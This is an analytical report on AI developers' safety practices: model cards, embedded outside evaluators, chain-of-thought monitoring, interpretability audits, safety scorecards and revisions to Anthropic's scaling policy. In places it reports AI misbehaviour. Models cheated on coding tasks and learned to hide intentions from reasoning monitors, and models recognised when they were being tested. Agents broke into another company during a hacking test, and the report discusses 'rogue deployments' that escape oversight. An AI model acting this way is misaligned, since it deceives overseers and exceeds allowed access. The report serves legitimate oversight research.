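Google told TechCrunch in early April that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. The report it published that month was six pages long, and critics complained that it didn't mention Google's safety framework. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

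OpenAI also told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 needed no separate card. When it added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 was less intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. xAI published nothing about its tests when it released Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied on X that it had skipped dangerous-capability tests, but xAI published no results until the model card came out six weeks after the release.

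These delays show that a developer can still claim to follow standard practice by deciding which models the practice covers, though they don't prove that any company failed to test. Google exempted experimental models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use, and OpenAI exempted models less capable than its most advanced ones. OpenAI's exemption is easier to defend, because a weaker model that works in a familiar way probably adds little danger. Google's depended on a label that the company could apply to any model for as long as it liked. California's reporting law now leaves developers less room for such exemptions.

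### Testing by outsiders before a release

An outside tester can find mistakes that a developer overlooks, and has less reason to play down a bad result. Several developers agreed at the UK's AI summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Meta had yet given what is now the UK AI Security Institute access to its next model. By the end of that year, the institute and its US counterpart had published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

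To get access, testers had to agree not to publish without OpenAI's written approval, according to contract extracts the company released in late 2025. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Even so, a tester who needs access to future models has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI over a current report.

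In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used confidential information. They proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 in January 2026, and considered the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

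METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that went further than earlier tests. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

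The four companies couldn't veto METR's report, but they could redact confidential details or leave the pilot without disclosure. METR acknowledges that it also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. Because companies could leave undisclosed, an adoption rate based on the report could overstate participation. If six companies had joined and two had left, readers would still see four participants and no refusals.

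These outside tests examine a model at only one stage of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, whereas some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses the model internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. Testing the final version couldn't have prevented the break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

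Investigating such an incident also takes more time than outsiders usually get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, initially invited for two days, spent six days at OpenAI looking into the attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt, who took part, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

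### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would place independent evaluators inside the company. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, with what he called "employee-like access". These evaluators could watch a model develop over months, read internal documents and ask staff why they had made a decision. The companies would be conceding much more than they do when they give an outside tester a finished model for three weeks.

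The promises left most of the terms open. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators had too little access, too few resources or no influence on decisions. OpenAI published its own principles ten days after Altman's pledge. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), they give a company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This can protect the public when a report describes a weakness criminals could exploit, but it can also postpone bad news.

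Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and had run a joint business group with Accenture since late 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

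Anthropic took the more substantial step on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

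Only METR has these rights. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows the latest public status of each arrangement at the two companies as of early December.

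| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, with access since October |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Review under way in October |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | At an early stage in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six staff for four months, announced in November |
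| OpenAI | METR | One large training run; monitoring of models | First assessment agreed in outline, second preliminarily |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, due to begin in early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Agreement signed |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publishing restriction is serious because access to internal models was a main reason for embedding evaluators. However, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI,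 and it will report which of its requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research can read OpenAI's internal material and, with the company's approval, talk to its staff. Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential to the pilot.

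Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported her remarks and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

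Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. He considers it plausible that they satisfy the weaker White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. The companies that signed the accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A forecaster in early December would have had to rely on that promise for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

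Contracts that let outside evaluators interview employees may also be less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

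### What deep access has produced

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November that give some idea of what embedded evaluators might achieve, though they came from a separate arrangement that began before the pledges. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

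METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A developer's own staff could have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders would probably not have heard about it.

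Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists the kinds of evidence missing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

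McCandlish's argument is reasonable for this subject, since a description of what speeds up AI research could itself speed up AI research. It would be much weaker for a report on a failed safeguard. The case also shows why the right to publish conclusions matters. METR couldn't show its evidence, but it could tell the public that it disagreed with the company. Under OpenAI's standard 2025 contract, it would have needed OpenAI's approval to do that.

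By early December, Anthropic had put its pledge into practice with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started on a narrower version. Neither company had yet had an embedded evaluator long enough to show that it would keep one whose findings were damaging. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment early that year. Those reports will be a better test than the announcements.

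### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The method is attractive to developers because the text already exists. They pay for the computing power to read it, but they don't have to change the model.

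The drawback of inspecting a model's reasoning is that the developer has to avoid training that reasoning to keep it informative, even when doing so would make the model look or behave better in the short run. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, as Baker and colleagues observed.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its lead authors were Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. The researchers signed as individuals, so the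 paper did not commit any company to these steps.

OpenAI had already adopted part of this. When it trained its o-series models with deliberative alignment, it hid the written reasoning from the model that graded the answers, so that the grader couldn't reward reasoning that merely looked good. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests for whether a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. They also found that a developer can often replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which keeps performance about the same and makes the reasoning easier to monitor, but takes more computing power to run.

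A company that adopts such a rule may still break it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that, during a small share of Claude Mythos Preview's training, a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the software that assigned rewards. A large training run combines many exercises written by different teams, and one wrong setting can expose the reasoning without anyone noticing. For a method like this, a forecaster has to consider the chance of a mistake as well as the chance that a company changes its mind.

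Outsiders can't easily check the practice, because OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning. Some outside groups have received the full text under special terms. METR got it from all four companies in its 2026 pilot, and Transluce's agreement includes it for a handful of OpenAI models. Apollo Research will also assess whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. The joint recommendation was that developers measure something similar.

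Reasoning monitors have spread quickly because they currently take little effort to use. Companies will face a harder decision if one of them finds a way to make models much faster or more capable by letting them reason in a form that people can't read. A company that refused to use such a model would fall behind, but using it would mean losing the monitor entirely. The current widespread use of reasoning monitors is little evidence of what companies would do then.

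### Interpretability before release and as research

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal calculations, which exist whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network meant to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept, such as flattery or a programming error.

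Anthropic tried such tools in a controlled exercise before relying on them for a product. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues described how they had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The exercise is better evidence for the value of deep access than for the value of any one tool, because the successful teams also learned a lot from the training data.

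Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its good conduct in tests might not have carried over to real use. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features related to this recognition, some kinds of misconduct became more frequent. This gave Anthropic a rough idea of how much the tests overstated good conduct, which would have been hard to learn from the model's answers alone. Anthropic released the model and has continued to use interpretability in later audits, including those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

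Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' messages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. A linear probe, the much simpler kind of detector described in the previous section, did better, especially on messages unlike those used to train it. The team didn't give up on sparse autoencoders or on interpretability.

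The two companies used sparse autoencoders for different purposes. Google DeepMind's researchers had enough labelled examples of what they were looking for to train a probe. Anthropic's auditors wanted to discover problems they hadn't thought of, so they had no examples to train one on. Sparse autoencoders can be useful for exploration even if they are poor detectors, so Anthropic's use of them doesn't refute Google DeepMind's result.

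Outsiders could mistake Google's decision for an implementation failure, like Anthropic's replacement of its blackmail scenarios. They only know that a simpler method had done better because the researchers published their negative result.

Anthropic's audits also do not yet settle whether a model is safe. The Future of Life Institute's panel objected that "detection is not prevention" and recommended that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as interpretability. An audit of internal features can give a developer a reason to delay a model, but Anthropic has set no numerical result that would require a delay. That makes interpretability easier to adopt than a capability threshold, because a company can include it in every audit without giving up control over the release.

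## Scorecards: how far companies have done what they promised

Case histories cover a few techniques, mostly at companies that chose to describe what they did. Researchers compiling a scorecard ask the same questions of many companies, so they are more likely to notice the ones that did nothing. Three recent scorecards have very different headline results: an average of 53%, a median of 18% and a top grade of C+.

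### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the commitments, using what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

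The White House hadn't specified what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers first had to decide. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The seventh commitment, for example, is to empower trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers made each of these an indicator with its own criteria. A company earned the trust and safety point only if it publicly identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority.

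Google earned all four of these points, OpenAI three and Anthropic two. OpenAI missed the trust and safety point, which only Google and Inflection earned, because it had described a safety committee but no trust and safety team. The researchers were more generous about child protection, giving Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

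Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole group settled the rest. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), only one more than Anthropic. The average score was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

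Results differ widely between the indicators behind these averages. The table lists six of them and how many companies earned the point for each. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

| What the company had to document | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what its model can do | 16 | 6 |
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 | 6 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 | 4 |
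| Results of safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Red-teaming for every danger listed in the commitment | 2 | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 | 1 |

All six Forum members documented some internal red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for the full list of dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. The indicator most similar to a new technique is a better starting point for forecasting its use than the 53% average.

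Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% on this commitment, with 11 companies at zero. The software company Palantir counts as a zero in these figures, but it gets full marks by default in the detailed results because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and 10 companies are at zero. The six Forum members earned 8 of 18 possible points, or 44%.

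Default points had a larger effect on the commitment to watermark content or otherwise record where it came from, which had the highest average score (92%). This commitment covers only audio and visual content, so companies whose main models produce neither got full marks automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Excluding those points from both its score and the maximum would give it 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. Because the commitment doesn't cover text, OpenAI also earned full marks while withholding its text watermark.

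### What a zero or a point can mean

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have been doing something it hadn't described. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Anthropic had described tools for managing access to its systems but hadn't specifically said that it restricts access to model weights, so it earned no point for doing so.

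Companies have a good reason to keep details of their security private, since publishing them could help a thief. They have much less reason to hide a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because outsiders can only take part if they know about it. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment that covers bounties, probably because they hadn't acted on it. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers, so missing documents probably don't explain all the low scores.

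Companies can also earn points for things they would have done without the promise. All 16 companies describe their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. OpenAI had let outsiders test GPT-4 before it made the commitments. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

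Companies' reasons for using a technique may not matter much for forecasting whether they will use it, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to campaign for a promise. If 70% of signatories use a technique and 60% would have used it anyway, the promise added only 10 percentage points. The study can't be used to estimate this effect because it has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign.

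The companies also agreed to these eight commitments, so the list probably leaves out the practices they would have resisted most. If so, the scores are too optimistic a guide to whether companies would adopt a costly technique that none of them has promised to use.

### What companies write in their safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored written policies rather than conduct. They assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

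Each criterion is scored from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50% because it set a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "severe harm" without defining it. A company also loses marks for writing that it "may" do something rather than that it "will".

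A score of 18% means that a typical framework contains a small part of what SaferAI would like to see. It doesn't mean that 18% of companies use a given practice, or that a company keeps 18% of its promises. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and point out that other industries took decades to develop the practices behind it.

They also calculated the score a company would get by copying the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 companies. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Four risk governance criteria show how the best provisions are spread across companies. The averages in the last row don't use SaferAI's weights.

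| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee for risk | 0% | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Simple average | 28% | 23% | 76% |

Every provision that counts towards the ceiling is already in some company's published framework. Another company can copy it without inventing anything, and can see that a similar business was willing to make the promise. If good provisions spread quickly, most companies would score close to the ceiling. The median company scores only a third of the ceiling, so they have spread slowly. The gap between the ceiling and 100% consists of things that no company has promised, in some cases perhaps because nobody knows how to do them.

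The gap is widest for risk governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. Most frameworks still lacked them more than two years after the experts in the 2023 survey endorsed them. For analysing and evaluating risk, the ceiling is only 39% and the median 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for this may not exist yet, so even a willing company would have little to adopt.

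The ceiling probably exaggerates what leading developers could easily do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the best score. A company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, so it isn't surprising that G42 does well on SaferAI's criteria. And picking the highest of 12 scores for each criterion favours any that the raters set too high by mistake. But these effects would have to be very large to account for a gap of 36 points.

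A bigger problem for forecasters is that companies don't always keep their written promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. Companies also sometimes do more than they promise. All 12 scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, yet four of them gave up a veto over METR's report in the 2026 pilot. The scores can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

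At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework. The 12 companies in the study did so, but Stelling and colleagues name six others that had promised one and hadn't published it, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). So 12 of these 18 companies, or 67%, kept the promise. Unlike the median of 18%, this figure is the share of companies that did a particular thing. But the test is undemanding, since Cohere's framework counts as much as Anthropic's.

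### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index judges companies more broadly, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, information sharing and the harm AI products already cause. The Institute gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their assessments.

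Anthropic earned a C+ (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each earned a C, and Meta earned a D+. On this scale, a C is 2 and a B is 3. Z.ai and Alibaba earned a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns whether a company could keep control of far more capable AI. None scored above a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed it.

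Unlike yes-or-no indicators, expert grades can reflect quality. An expert can give little credit for a superficial test, for instance. But outsiders can't check the grading, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. They can't tell whether Anthropic's C+ reflects general agreement or a mixture of Bs and Ds.

The grades also depend on much more than the use of safety techniques. Reviewers criticised several companies for seeking military work and for weakening their pledges to pause development. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026, although by then it had the best grade for risk assessment. So a lower overall grade is weak evidence that a company has stopped using a particular technique. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production.

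As in the White House study, companies that disclose little may get lower marks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to the survey, and all three companies that failed are among these four. Those three may take fewer precautions than the others, or the panel may have had less evidence of what they do.

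The Institute also campaigns on AI risk. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition for the Institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". The Institute's projects include a public statement against unsafe superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. According to Axios, several panel members share the Institute's serious concerns about advanced AI.

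The Institute says it publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and low grades serve that purpose. This is a reason to be cautious about how low the grades are, but less of a reason to doubt the ranking, because a panel that was too strict with every company would still put them in roughly the right order. The index may also affect the behaviour it measures. Tegmark told Axios that it was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in thinking so.

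### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Businesses that use these open-weight models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

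Mistral has a good point about some techniques, such as misuse classifiers, which it can run on its own services but not on copies of its models that customers have installed elsewhere. A forecaster should leave those copies out of the calculation, because it would be unfair to count a missing classifier on them as a refusal to adopt the technique. Wang and colleagues similarly think governments should tailor commitments to each company's role, because it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights.

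Mistral can still filter its training data, test for dangerous capabilities before release, and publish the safety framework it promised in 2024 while releasing its models' weights. These measures are arguably more important for an open-weight model, because Mistral can't recall one after people have downloaded it. Publishing weights also can't fully explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and Alibaba do the same and did somewhat better.

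### Why 53%, 18% and C+ are compatible

The three scorecards measured different things and covered different companies. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed about their conduct, SaferAI measured how complete and firm their written policies were, and the Future of Life Institute collected expert opinions of their overall conduct. The table shows results for companies that appear in at least two of the scorecards.

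| Company | Disclosed conduct (White House commitments) | Written policy (SaferAI) | Expert judgement (AI Safety Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

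Anthropic, for example, got very different marks for its work with outside testers. The White House study gave it the full point for outside red-teaming because it had described working with biosecurity experts. SaferAI gave its framework 50% for letting third parties repeat its capability tests, but 10% for outside checks on the safeguards around released models, because Anthropic had made no firm promise of such checks. The Institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment as a whole. These marks can all be accurate if Anthropic used outside testers but promised less than it could have, and the experts were only moderately impressed by its risk assessment.

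Converting the results to a common scale and averaging them would be a mistake. For example, dividing Anthropic's 2.66 by 4.3, the value of an A+, gives 62%, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has done 62% of anything.

The scorecards agree more on how the companies rank. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three, and Cohere comes last among the eight companies that appear in both of the first two scorecards. One exception is the order of Meta and Google. Meta narrowly beats Google in SaferAI's study because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

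This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies, because all three groups relied heavily on the companies' own documents. It may partly reflect which companies are most willing to publish. The researchers also recorded each company's position at a particular date, so a practice followed for years could earn the same credit as one begun the month before.

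## Safety frameworks over time: what happened when a promise became costly

We can tell whether a company keeps a safety promise when doing so works against its interests only by comparing successive versions of its safety framework and looking at what it did when a model reached a threshold. A scorecard can't show this. Anthropic has the longest record, because it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It also started with an unusually demanding promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

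### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safeguards.

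Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would cross that threshold just after one test and grow fourfold before the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3.

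The exceptions were narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It said in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, the company said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

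The second version, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the testing rules that would have triggered it. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because Anthropic no longer thought anyone could estimate such a margin reliably. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its public log of changes that it missed some of the original requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one subject hadn't designed the tests around the margin. These were small lapses, and outsiders know about them only because the company reported them. Anthropic improved its tracking after leaving out the techniques, but it responded to the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rule.

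A more important change concerned competitors. Under a clause that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This is close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that from then on all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Many readers nevertheless kept treating the pledge as binding.

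The table follows the pledge through the later versions.

| Version | If the safeguards aren't ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay the release | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Same pledge, with room for interim measures | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause | Delay only if clearly in the lead, or to match rivals who all have strong safeguards |
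| 3.4 (July 2026) | "Would strongly consider pausing" | Same as 3.0 |

Anthropic made two smaller revisions just before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. In one, on 31 March, it dropped its promise to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before training models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would review all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for possibly abandoning one of its earliest promises just when it would have applied.

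On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.1 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That argument is reasonable for this particular danger, but changing the standard so soon before having to meet it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the old standard was mistaken or Anthropic just couldn't meet it.

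### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include protecting the most capable models against theft by well-resourced attackers.

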